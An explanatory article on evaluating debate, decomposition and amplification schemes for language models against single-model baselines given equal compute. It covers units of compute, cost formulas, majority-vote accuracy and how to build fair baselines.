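# Equal-compute baselines for evaluating decomposition, debate and recursive oversight schemes

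## Why decomposition and debate schemes need a baseline with equal compute

An equal-compute baseline is a simple system, usually one language model working alone, that gets as much computation as the more elaborate system it is compared with. Researchers use these baselines to evaluate structured schemes, in which several model calls (each a run of a model on one prompt) decompose, criticise, debate or combine work on a single task. These schemes use many calls per question, while the baseline in an ordinary comparison uses one. Even without any structure, models tend to answer more accurately when they try a question several times or reason at greater length. So when a scheme beats a single call, the improvement may come from the structure, the extra computation, or both.

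Some researchers developed these schemes to get better answers. Others developed them for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, as a way for people to supervise models more capable than themselves. Both groups use the word "debate", but for procedures that differ in most respects.

### Calls, samples and thinking tokens

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different reasoning and answers on different tries. A single greedy pass is one call to the model with greedy decoding. It takes about the least compute of any way to get an answer, and it is an easy baseline for a new method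 to beat.

Drawing more samples from a model is a very simple way to use more compute. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples lead the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. Instead of generating one greedy chain, self-consistency samples many chains independently (40 per question in the paper's main experiments) and takes the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning. The method needs no extra training, second model or exchange between the samples. However, a program must be able to compare the answers, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters, so the method can't take a majority vote over essays.

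A model can also use more compute by writing one longer chain of reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) measures this in thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer.

### The schemes and what they are for

Factored cognition breaks reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. *Factored Cognition*, a project of the non-profit research organisation Ought, explored whether people who each contribute a little and never see the big picture can together solve a hard problem. Its thought experiment starts with a person who has 15 minutes and a computer. They can look things up and weigh considerations, but they cannot learn an unfamiliar field of physics. The person may then delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also has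 15 minutes of subjective time, but runs so fast that its answer comes back at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. In the next step, each copy gets 100 copies of its own, and so on.

Amplification and distillation turn the idea into a training method. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, were concerned with tasks that no single person can perform or judge, such as designing a transit system. Ordinary training fails there because nobody can say which outputs are good. Their procedure goes as follows:

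1. A human expert takes a hard question and writes a subquestion that would help with it.
2. The current model answers the subquestion. The two steps repeat a fixed number of times.
3. The human combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. (This is amplification.)
4. The model trains to give that combined answer directly, in one call. (This is distillation.)
5. The improved model takes the place of the old one, and the cycle starts again on harder questions.

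To save human effort, a second model learns to imitate the expert and produces most of the training data. The tree of subquestions exists only during training. The finished model answers directly and may use a method unrelated to the decomposition.

Judge-mediated debate has the same purpose. In the game proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one wins exactly when the other loses. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge can start out knowing nothing about passports, because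 each debater has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other side. The scheme depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues leave to experiment.

The theoretical case for debate borrows from complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial-time computation who sees one answer with its supporting evidence can settle questions in the class NP. The same judge watching optimal debaters can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which is believed to be much larger. The argument restricts only the judge's computing power and allows the debaters an unlimited amount. It therefore shows what a weak judge can supervise, but has no bearing on whether debate is a good use of a fixed compute budget.

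Multi-agent debate, in the sense common since 2023, has no separate judge and no winner in its basic form. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) run several copies of one model. Each copy answers the question independently, then reads the other copies' answers and updates its own. The update step can be repeated, usually until the copies agree. The aim was more accurate arithmetic, better chess moves and biographies with fewer invented facts. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the process takes more compute than a single call.

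*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) also separates oversight from debate among peers, which affects what counts as a fair comparison. A scheme meant to improve answers uses its full compute on every question, and final accuracy is the obvious measure of success. A supervision scheme uses most of its compute in training. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the debate can stop as soon as the models have stated their answers. Such a scheme succeeds if the judge's verdicts reward true answers; *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the goal as an accurate training signal on questions too hard for humans to judge directly. The usual comparison is then consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer before the same judge. A scheme could be an inefficient way to improve accuracy and still be a good way to supervise models,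 or the reverse.

### Three agents, two rounds, six calls

Suppose three copies of a model debate for two rounds, where round one consists of their independent answers and round two of their revisions. That makes six calls. In general, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, puts it, K agents running for T rounds make roughly K times T calls where a single agent makes one. (Conventions differ. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, do not count the independent answers as a round, so for them three agents and two rounds of debate make nine responses.)

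Suppose the debate gets more questions right than one call does. The gain could have come from the agents reading and criticising one another, as the name suggests, but it could also have come from drawing three independent answers instead of one, or from writing several times as much reasoning.

If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 60% of samples, the majority answer from five independent samples is right about 68% of the time. This uses only five of the six calls and involves no communication between them. A debate that scored 68% on such questions would look eight points better than a single sample even if the discussion had contributed nothing. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of model to explain why voting works. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model already favours, so where the model is right in only 40% of samples,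 the same vote lowers accuracy to about 32%, and more votes push it further towards zero.

An evaluator who wants to know what the debate added should therefore give the single model comparable compute, either as a vote over more samples or as one long chain of thought. Du and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote in their reasoning experiments, but Huang and colleagues note that the vote was over three responses, which matches the number of agents but leaves out the calls the agents used to revise their answers. Matching the number of calls is not quite enough either, because in round two every agent also reads the other agents' answers, which takes more compute.

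The confound says nothing against debate. It means that a win over a single call leaves open whether debating helped.

### What decomposition-based alignment proposals assume

Whether decomposition and debate outperform a baseline with equal compute is mostly a question of money for a product team, but for alignment it bears on whether a family of proposals can work. These proposals assume that many calls to a limited reasoner can stand in for a more capable one. Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a human can coordinate several copies of a model to perform better than one copy does. *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* gives a stronger version, the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, that every question decomposes into easier subquestions whose answers determine the answer to the original. If that fails at some level of difficulty, amplification may stall there. The guide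 argues that debate also depends on a version of the hypothesis, because each debate follows one path down the tree of subquestions, from the disputed answer to a step simple enough for the judge to check.

Evidence for such a hypothesis is easy to misread. In Ought's thought experiment, the 100 assistants contribute 25 hours of work between them. A person with 25 hours of help should do better than a person with 15 minutes, so that result gives little support to the idea that thinking divides into 15-minute pieces. A better test compares the assistants with one person who works for 25 hours without interruption, keeps everything in view and has time to learn the field. If the assistants match that person, dividing the work did no harm, but if they fall well short, the division lost something. An experiment that compares a tree of language model calls with a single call has the same problem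 as the comparison with the 15-minute person, because the tree uses more compute.

There is a good objection to holding amplification to this standard. Christiano and colleagues say that the collaboration need not be efficient, only that it must help "at all". If ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy, the result is still a useful target for training, and distillation then trains the model to produce the improvement in a single call. *Capability amplification*, an essay on the underlying idea, is open about the extra computation. It defines amplification as turning a weak policy into a strong one, typically by using more computation and applying the weak policy many times. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* compares this with the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a computation-heavy search finds better moves than the network's first guess and the network then trains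 to pick those moves without searching. On this view, one copy is the right baseline because training has to improve on one copy.

A scheme that loses to an equal-compute majority vote may still provide a usable training signal. But the vote provides one too, without needing a human to write subquestions, so a defender of decomposition has to say what it adds. One possible answer is that decomposition lets the model answer harder questions. Voting fails on questions that the model usually gets wrong, while a good decomposition might turn them into questions it usually gets right. Another possible answer is that decomposition helps with oversight. In amplification, the way the human combines subanswers reflects a judgement of what a good answer is, which a majority vote among copies of the model does not. Both answers attribute a benefit to the scheme's structure. Supporting the first requires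 comparisons with a baseline that has the same compute but lacks that structure. The second needs a further measure, because accuracy on questions with known answers does not show whose judgement the answers reflect.

Compute requirements also affect adoption. Irving and colleagues want safe methods to be competitive with unsafe ones. If a supervised system needs far more computation than an unsupervised one to reach the same quality, a developer in a hurry has a reason to skip the supervision. An equal-compute comparison is one way to find out how strong that reason is.

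### The demand for equal-compute baselines, 2023 to 2026

- **2023.** Most papers on reasoning methods did not match costs. Wang and colleagues later named two exceptions from that year: Shinn and colleagues, who reported performance against the number of queries to the model, and Olausson and colleagues, who evaluated a method for repairing code against the number of tokens generated. In October Huang and colleagues called for "baselines with equivalent inference costs" for any method that uses several responses, and applied the demand to multi-agent debate.
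- **2024.** Smit and colleagues tested debate systems against single-agent and sampled baselines over a range of settings. In June Wang and colleagues turned the demand into a rule, that a reasoning strategy counts as effective only if it beats a baseline of equivalent budget, and proposed to state budgets in queries, tokens and money.
- **2025.** Kapoor and colleagues argued that evaluations of AI agents in general should control for cost. Zhang and colleagues objected that authors of new debate methods often compared them only with direct prompting of one model. Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote over the debaters' own first answers, a baseline that by construction costs less than the debate.
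- **2026.** Tran and Kiela held thinking tokens equal between single models and several multi-agent designs in April. In May *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) set debate beside copies that revise their own answers in isolation, with token costs for both. Jwalapuram and colleagues audited multi-agent systems against greedy and sampled baselines, and Kim and colleagues matched the number of iterations on tasks that involve tools. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared nine published studies in one accounting framework and added a checklist for reviewers.

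## How to count the compute used in answering

An evaluator could match the debate, which has three agents, two rounds and six calls, with three, six, nine or twelve samples from a single model, depending on the unit of compute. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi records six quantities for every system: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, independent samples, and uses of outside tools and verifiers. The log also includes the number of calls and an estimate of the arithmetic operations. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compares systems on each quantity separately and never adds the quantities together, since there is no way to convert seconds into tool calls.

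Each of these units understates the compute that some schemes use. The worked figures in this section show by how much, and all of them use that debate, with a question of 500 tokens and answers of 500 tokens including the reasoning.

### Calls and independent samples

Model calls are the easiest to count. Wang and colleagues note in their work on token economies that an evaluator can usually work out the number of calls before running anything, which helps with planning. They treat this count as a rough proxy, and they count every sampled output as a separate query, even when one request returns several.

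Counting calls ignores their length. This understates the compute used by debate, because the later calls also read the other agents' answers, and overstates the compute used by a decomposition scheme if most of its calls are very short.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, three methods made nearly the same number of queries but differed much more in how many tokens they used. Each method was allowed up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Self-consistency drew 20 samples, a debate among six agents over three rounds made 18 queries, and Reflexion, in which a model attempts a problem, criticises its attempt and tries again, made 19.

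The number of independent samples is even smaller. It includes only answers that the model produced without access to the others, so the example debate has three, all from round one. This unit measures how many separate chances a system had to find the right answer, which is what a majority vote exploits. It favors debate more than any other unit does, because the second round isn't counted at all. It is also useless for measuring a single long chain of reasoning, which is one sample whether it runs to 200 tokens or 20,000.

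### Thinking tokens and total tokens

Tran and Kiela hold thinking tokens fixed across single-agent and multi-agent systems, and they kept the planners and aggregators in their multi-agent designs close to budget-neutral where they could. Thinking tokens exclude prompts, so the comparison doesn't count the text an agent reads from other agents. This favours systems whose members exchange a lot of text, so it cannot explain their finding that single agents usually did at least as well.

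Total tokens are input tokens plus output tokens over all calls. Wang and colleagues prefer this unit because it gives a reasonable indication of both delay and cost, and does not favour a particular model or provider. But it counts input and output tokens equally, even though models read faster than they write. A model can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to generate its output one token at a time. Many providers also charge less for input. Counting total tokens therefore makes debate look slower and more expensive than it is.

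### How many samples one debate is worth

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of single samples that use as many tokens as one debate. Let a prompt have p tokens and a completion have ℓ tokens, so that one sample costs p + ℓ. The derivation for K agents and T rounds has three steps:

1. Each of the KT calls reads the question and writes an answer, so together they cost KT(p + ℓ).
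2. From the second round on, each agent also reads the K − 1 answers that the other agents wrote in the previous round. Over T − 1 rounds this adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ.
3. Dividing the sum by p + ℓ gives the cost in samples. With r for the completion's share of a sample's tokens, ℓ/(p + ℓ), the result is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

In the example, K = 3, T = 2 and r = 0.5. The calls count as 6 samples and the extra reading counts as 1 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 more, so the debate uses as much compute as 9 samples. A baseline of 6 samples would match the number of calls but use a third fewer tokens.

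Some debates repeat the full history in every round. In round t each agent then reads all K answers, including its own, from each of the t − 1 rounds before, and the cost becomes

KT + ½K²T(T − 1)r.

In the example, this gives 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 samples. The extra 1.5 all comes from agents rereading their own answers, because with two rounds there is only one earlier round to read. The gap between the two versions grows quickly with more rounds, since the first formula grows linearly with T and the second quadratically. Three agents over four rounds use the equivalent of 21 samples if they read only the latest answers and 39 if they read everything. For the six agents and three rounds that Wang and colleagues tested, which take 18 calls, an r of 0.5 would give 48 samples if agents read only the latest answers and 72 if they read everything.

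The compute used by the example debate depends heavily on r. If the question is one line and the answer is long, r is close to 1 and the debate uses nearly as much compute as 12 samples. If the agents are discussing a document of 9,500 tokens and write 500 tokens each, r is 0.05 and the debate uses as much as 6.3 samples, because most of the compute goes to rereading the document for every call.

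The formula also assumes that agents send one another their whole completion. Many models now reason at length before stating a short answer, and agents in a debate can exchange only the answers. If the 500-token completions in the example end in 50-token answers and only those are exchanged, the extra reading falls from 3 samples to 0.3. The formula also leaves out the call added by a final judge or aggregator. It is good for planning a comparison, but an evaluator who has logs should use the measured token counts.

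### Money

Wang and colleagues write the price of using a model through a provider's interface as

c = a1 · (input tokens) + a2 · (output tokens),

where a1 and a2 are the provider's prices per token. If the two prices are equal, money and total tokens give the same ranking. Otherwise the bill depends on the mix. The example debate reads 6,000 tokens (1,500 in the first round and 4,500 in the second) and writes 3,000. Suppose output costs four times as much as input. In units of the input price, the debate then costs 6,000 + 12,000 = 18,000, and one sample costs 500 + 2,000 = 2,500. The debate is now worth 7.2 samples, down from 9, because most of its extra tokens are cheap ones.

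Requesting several outputs from one prompt in a single request favours voting, because the input counts once and only the outputs multiply. This reduces the count for every sample in a vote, but only for the first round of a debate, since each agent has a different prompt after that. When both methods are counted this way, the debate uses 17,000 tokens, equivalent to a vote over 8.25 samples.

Buyers care about cost, and money is the natural unit when a scheme mixes models with different prices. But it measures computation poorly because providers change their prices and offer discounts. A baseline matched to a scheme on cost could stop matching a year later, even if both still used the same amount of computation.

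### FLOPs

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. When a language model processes a token, each parameter it uses takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A model with N active parameters therefore uses about 2N FLOPs per token, for both input and output tokens. N includes only active parameters because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token.

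This makes FLOPs the right correction when models differ in size. Tran and Kiela ran several models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 3 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which uses all of its 70 billion. By the rule of thumb, a token takes 6 billion FLOPs in the first and 140 billion in the second, so the same number of thinking tokens takes about 23 times as much computation in the larger model. Tran and Kiela compare systems only within one model, so this difference doesn't affect those comparisons. In a scheme where a small model generates most of the tokens and a large one decides, a token count could badly misstate the compute used.

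The 2N rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to all the tokens before it. In a standard transformer (the usual design for language models) with L layers of width d, attention takes roughly 4Lnd additional FLOPs for a token with n predecessors. Such a model has about 12Ld² parameters, so the 2N term is 24Ld² and attention increases it by a fraction n/(6d). With a width of 4,096, the increase is 4% when 1,000 tokens precede the current one and reaches 100% at about 25,000. Designs with attention that uses less compute reach 100% only after more tokens. The correction is negligible for short debates but significant for one very long chain of reasoning.

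Caching causes an error in the other direction. A server can store its intermediate results for a repeated prompt, so later calls that begin with the same text skip most of the computation needed to read it. Applying 2N to every input token then overstates the compute used, which is a reason to log cached and uncached prompt tokens separately, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi does.

In the example, caching increases the number of single samples that match the debate's compute, because it reduces the compute for sampling by a larger proportion than the compute for debate. If the server processes the question once, the debate still has to process 3,000 tokens of other agents' answers and generate 3,000 of its own, for a total of 6,500 including the question. After the first reading of the question, each single sample takes only 500 tokens, so the same 6,500 tokens are enough for 12 samples.

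Providers of many commercial models do not publish N, so outsiders cannot apply the rule to those models. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports FLOPs only as a proxy, separately from the dollar figures.

### Elapsed time, tools and verifiers

Elapsed time can mean the sum of the durations of all calls, or the time along the critical path, which is the longest sequence of steps that have to wait for each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks evaluators to state which one they use. Suppose a model writes 50 tokens per second and reading takes no time. Along the critical path, a vote takes 10 seconds however many samples it uses, as long as there is enough hardware to run them in parallel. The debate takes 20 seconds, because round two has to wait for round one. A single chain of 3,000 tokens, as many as the debate writes, takes 60 seconds. Voting is therefore the fastest of the three by critical-path time,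 and the single long chain is the slowest. By summed time, the debate and the long chain both take 60 seconds, and a vote over nine samples takes 90.

Token counts also leave out work done outside the model, such as running a compiler, testing a program or querying a search engine. The returned text adds input tokens to the next prompt, but the run itself adds none. Ignoring tool use favours whichever system uses tools more. The advantage is larger than the uncounted computation alone would give, because a test run shows whether a program works, and a model without the test may not be able to find that out by thinking for longer. The number of tool uses should therefore be recorded separately.

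A verifier that is a language model is easier to handle, because its work can be counted in tokens. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, had models plan disaster-response workflows from 26 software tools and tried a verifier that chose among the leading plans. They counted the verifier's calls separately from the budget for generating plans. That is reasonable for comparing ways to generate plans, but a comparison of complete systems would have to add the two.

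For the example debate, the units give these equivalents:

| Unit held equal | Single samples per debate |
|---|---|
| Independent samples | 3 |
| Calls | 6 |
| Output tokens | 6 |
| Money, output at four times the input price | 7.2 |
| Money, same prices, one input charge per batch | 8.25 |
| Total tokens, agents read the last round | 9 |
| Total tokens, agents read the full history | 10.5 |
| FLOPs without attention, question cached | 12 |
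| Time along the critical path | no limit, given enough hardware |

The largest finite figure is four times the smallest, so an "equal-compute" vote is hard to interpret unless the unit of compute is stated.

### The cost of a decomposition tree

In a decomposition scheme the number of calls grows with the depth of the tree. If every question splits into b subquestions, and the splitting continues for d levels below the original question, there is 1 question at the top, b on the next level, b² on the one after, and so on down to b^d. The total is

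(b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

A decomposition tree with branching factor b = 3 and depth d = 3 uses 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 calls. Ought's thought experiment, with b = 100, has 101 workers after one step and 10,101 after two.

The formula counts one call per question, which is often too few because a model that splits a question must also combine the answers. If splitting and combining are separate calls, the 13 questions above the bottom level take two calls each and the total rises to 53.

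Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a model that pauses, opens a fresh context for one subtask, and resumes when the answer comes back. A question with three subquestions needs four runs of the model, one before each subquestion and one after the last. The same tree therefore takes 13 × 4 + 27 = 79 runs. How much compute the 39 resumptions take depends on how the system stores a paused context. The model can continue where it stopped if the system keeps the intermediate results, but it has to reread the whole context if the system keeps only the text.

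In recursive systems, the size of the largest active context is also easy to mistake for compute. Yang and colleagues prove that a recursive model can solve any problem that takes time exponential in S with an active context only proportional to S, provided S is at least the length of the input. A single unbroken chain would need a context of exponential length for the same problems. The theorem bounds only working memory, so the recursive model may still have to generate exponentially many tokens. It may also generate more tokens than necessary, because the basic model solves a repeated subquestion each time it appears unless the system stores finished answers for reuse (memoization). If a report states only that recursion solved a hard problem "within 1,000 tokens of context", readers therefore cannot tell how much compute it used.

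Short contexts do reduce the compute per token somewhat. If each of the 40 calls in the tree handles 1,000 tokens and a single chain handles 40,000, the token counts are equal, but tokens in the tree have 500 predecessors on average and tokens in the chain have 20,000. For the model of width 4,096, attention adds about 2% to the tree's compute and about 81% to the chain's, so matching on tokens gives the single model nearly 1.8 times as many FLOPs as the tree.

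The branching factor in a configuration file may also differ from the one that actually occurred. Chen and colleagues used a search method that could request several continuations at once. With the same settings, its requests amounted to one continuation at a time on GPT-4o-mini, but it did combine several on Qwen3.5-9B. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the branching that took place.

### When the budget is not the compute used

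An evaluator who has chosen a unit can still record the wrong number. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Tran and Kiela, who limited thinking tokens and then checked how many each system used. For Google's Gemini 2.5 models, they set the limit with the thinking budget parameter, which Google's documentation describes as a guide, not a hard cap. They recorded the number of thinking tokens the interface reported, and made a second estimate by counting the words of reasoning it displayed and assuming ten tokens per seven words.

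Gemini 2.5 Flash worked alone on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, its reported thinking averaged 1,687 tokens, while its displayed reasoning came to only 251 words, or about 359 tokens. With a budget of 1,000, the figures were 637 and about 354. So a tenfold increase in the budget raised the reported thinking by a factor of 2.6 and left the displayed reasoning almost unchanged.

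Tran and Kiela call the reported counts inflated and suggest they may include reasoning that the interface never displays. If so, the reported count could be the better measure of computation, since hidden reasoning takes computation too. Outsiders can't check this, and Tran and Kiela ask providers to explain how they calculate the count.

Designs given equal budgets also used different numbers of thinking tokens. At the 10,000-token setting, the reported count for the debate was 4,390, 2.6 times that of the single agent. At the smallest setting, 100 tokens, the reported count was 84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone, 320 for a chain of agents and 403 for an ensemble. The chain and the ensemble may have exceeded the budget because the models have a minimum budget per call, and a small total divided among several agents would give each less than that minimum.

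Researchers can enforce a cap on open models, but a similar gap between budget and use appears for a simpler reason: the model stops when it has finished. On FRAMES, another set of multi-step questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B with a cap of 10,000 used 1,307 thinking tokens alone, 4,061 in a debate and 5,571 in an ensemble. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes a resource as controlled if both systems have the same budget or the same ceiling, and gives Tran and Kiela's thinking tokens as an example. Yet token use here differed more than fourfold under the same ceiling. Tran and Kiela defend matching the requested budget on the grounds that it is the only thing a researcher can directly control with Gemini. That is fair, but papers should report the tokens used as well.

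Another error is to count only the tokens in the candidates a search method keeps, when it often generates many more and discards them. In one analysis, Chen and colleagues pooled candidates from two runs. An estimate based on the candidates they kept came to 232,000 tokens per task, close enough to the 238,000 used by plain independent sampling to make the comparison look equal-compute. Counting everything both runs had generated gave 414,000, about 1.74 times as many as sampling used.

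In the same study, independent sampling produced an average of 2.03 distinct responses per task when requests used a fixed random seed, and 3.96 when they didn't. Repeated copies of a response use as much compute as different ones but add no new attempt at the problem, so a fixed seed can handicap a sampling baseline even when its token count looks fair.

Finally, the systems have to work on the same tasks. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,196 runs from a competition on maintaining industrial equipment. Runs with a single agent sent the model 121,000 tokens on average, and runs with several agents sent 63,000. These averages would show that adding agents roughly halves token use only if both kinds of run covered the same tasks.

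But the single-agent and multi-agent groups had different tasks. The single-agent group included work-order tasks, such as deciding which repairs to a chiller over three years could be grouped together, and these averaged 244,000 tokens. Without them, Patel and colleagues' figures give a single-agent average of about 61,000, almost exactly the multi-agent figure. The difference came from one type of task, so the comparison doesn't show whether several agents use fewer tokens than one.

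Ranking the categories by elapsed time gave a different order again. The multi-agent runs took 203 seconds on average, the longest of any category, while the work-order runs took 145 seconds despite using nearly four times as many tokens. Patel and colleagues attribute the extra time to coordination between agents and recommend reporting duration together with tokens.

Patel and colleagues halved the call counts in their logs because the raw files recorded each request and its response as separate calls. Token use also varied widely between runs. The median run sent 54,000 tokens and the mean was 110,000, with the top tenth of runs accounting for 42.5% of all tokens sent. When usage is this uneven, a few long runs can determine whether two systems appear to have had the same average budget.

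## How to build the single-model baseline and what each comparison can show

After choosing a unit of compute, an evaluator must decide how the single model should use its compute. The model can answer many times, think for longer, or do some of both, and these can give quite different accuracies for the same amount of compute. A poor choice makes the structured scheme look better than it is.

### Voting over several samples

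The most common baseline is self-consistency. It requires one prompt for all k samples, a sampling temperature above zero, a parser that extracts the final answers, and a tie-breaking rule fixed in advance.

In the original work on self-consistency, Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 to 0.7 and a parser that searched for the words "The answer is". On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, PaLM-540B scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. Weighting each vote by the sample's probability, adjusted for length, gave about the same score (74.1%) because the model assigned its samples almost equal probabilities. A plain count is therefore good enough for a baseline.

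The parser needs care because a correct answer in an unexpected format isn't counted in the vote. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) got disappointing results from voting in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* and suspect that parsing was part of the reason. An evaluator should check how many samples the parser rejects before concluding that voting is weak.

In a debate, the evaluator can take a vote over the first-round answers without any additional calls. For larger votes, the evaluator can draw one large pool of samples per question and use subsets of it to estimate accuracy at every smaller vote size k.

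### When voting helps and when it hurts

In the binomial model that Wang and colleagues use in their work on token economies, each question has its own probability p that a sample is right. If there are two possible answers and k is odd, the vote is right with probability

Σ C(k, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over all j greater than k/2,

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of k.

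To see why p = 0.5 is the dividing line, suppose two more samples join the vote. They can change the result only if the vote was within one of a tie. They turn a wrong result into a right one if the right answer was one vote behind and both new samples are right, and they do the reverse if it was one vote ahead and both are wrong. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the difference between these two probabilities is

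C(k, (k − 1)/2) · (p(1 − p))^((k + 1)/2) · (2p − 1).

Only the last factor can be negative, so additional samples help when p is above one half and hurt when it is below. The benefit shrinks as samples are added. With p = 0.6, going from one sample to three adds 4.8 percentage points, from three to five adds 3.5, and from five to seven adds 2.8.

A benchmark mixes questions of both kinds. Suppose one has 100 yes-or-no questions, of which the model gets 50 right in 90% of samples, 30 right in 60% of samples, and 20 right in 30% of samples. The expected numbers of correct answers, rounded, are:

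| Samples in the vote | 50 questions, p = 0.9 | 30 questions, p = 0.6 | 20 questions, p = 0.3 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 69.0 |
| 5 | 49.6 | 20.5 | 3.3 | 73.3 |
| 9 | 50.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 73.9 |
| 25 | 50.0 | 25.4 | 0.3 | 75.7 |
| No limit | 50.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 80.0 |

If a debate among three agents over two rounds scored 73% here, it would beat a single call by four points but lose by about one point to a vote over nine samples. Nine samples use as many total tokens as the debate in the previous section.

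The total in the table rises smoothly towards 80% even though accuracy on the hardest questions falls throughout. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled how p varies across questions with a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. This pattern matches the curves they measured on real benchmarks. They also found that more samples lowered accuracy on the questions where the most common answer was wrong.

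With more than two possible answers, voting can help even when the model is right in well under half of its samples, because the right answer only has to be more common than each wrong answer. Say a model is right in 40% of samples on a question with four options, and its errors fall evenly on the other three. A vote over five samples, with ties broken at random, is right about 51% of the time, compared with 32% on a yes-or-no question. If the model instead gave one particular wrong answer in 50% of samples, adding more samples would eventually push the vote's accuracy toward zero.

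Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that the probability of a correct vote approaches 1 whenever the right answer is the most likely one. This may be happening in their data on multiple-choice formal logic questions, where Llama3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 38% in single runs and a vote over five samples scored 52%.

### One longer chain of thought, or several

The simplest way to spend the budget on thinking is to give one call a larger token allowance, but as the previous section explained, models often stop long before they reach it. Iacobacci and colleagues made their models continue by inserting "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped early. This makes the compute easier to match, although a model that has already finished may not use the extra tokens well.

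The evaluator can also split the budget, for example by voting over three chains of 8,000 tokens instead of using one chain of 24,000. A chain may consist of several calls in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. This still counts as a single-model baseline as long as the model doesn't see one chain while writing another.

It is hard to predict whether one long chain or a vote over several shorter ones will work better for a given token budget. Iacobacci and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. With 6,000 thinking tokens in total, one chain scored 63% and a vote over three chains scored 53%. With 12,000, the vote scored higher, 70% to 67%, and with 24,000, the single chain did, 67% to 63%. Each problem is worth more than three percentage points, so much of this variation could be noise. Since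 neither form appears to be always better, a careful evaluation should include both.

### Best of k with a verifier

When a task's answers can be checked, for example by running a program's tests, the baseline can draw k samples and return one that passes. If each sample is right with probability p and the verifier is perfect, this succeeds whenever at least one sample is right, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and five samples, that is 83%. A majority vote over the same five samples would be right only 16% of the time if the wrong samples all agreed.

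The difference can be large. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Wang and colleagues drew 100 samples from GPT-4 for each of 100 puzzles. The top answer was right for 17% of the puzzles, but at least one sample was right for 56%. A few lines of code can check whether an expression equals 24, so a fair baseline on this task would score 56%. If only the structured scheme could run this check, it would get credit for gains that came from the checker.

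Some evaluations give a method a verifier that nobody would have in real use. Wang and colleagues found that Reflexion relied heavily on an oracle that told the model when it had reached the right answer. They recommend comparing methods that have an oracle only with other methods that have one.

A model can also check its own answers, but this is much less reliable. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether its answers to MATH, a set of competition problems, were correct, it accepted 91% of the right ones and rejected 46% of the wrong ones. If those rates held for a question with p = 0.3, discarding the rejected answers would raise the share of right answers from 30% to 42%. On HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts, GPT-4 rejected only 3% of its wrong answers, so discarding rejected answers would remove almost nothing.

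### One call that reads all the samples

For essays, plans and reports, the usual replacement for a vote is to draw k samples and then make one more call, in which the model reads the question and all k samples and writes a final answer. Iacobacci and colleagues call this Summary, and it was their best method overall. With this method and 24,000 thinking tokens, including the final call's, Qwen3-8B scored 80% on AIME 2024.

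The budget should include the tokens the final call uses to read the question and every sampled answer. In the previous section's example, with a 500-token question and 500-token answers, k samples take 1,000 × k tokens and the final call takes another 500 × k + 1,000. The debate used 9,000 tokens, which is between the totals for five samples and a final call (8,500) and six samples and a final call (10,000).

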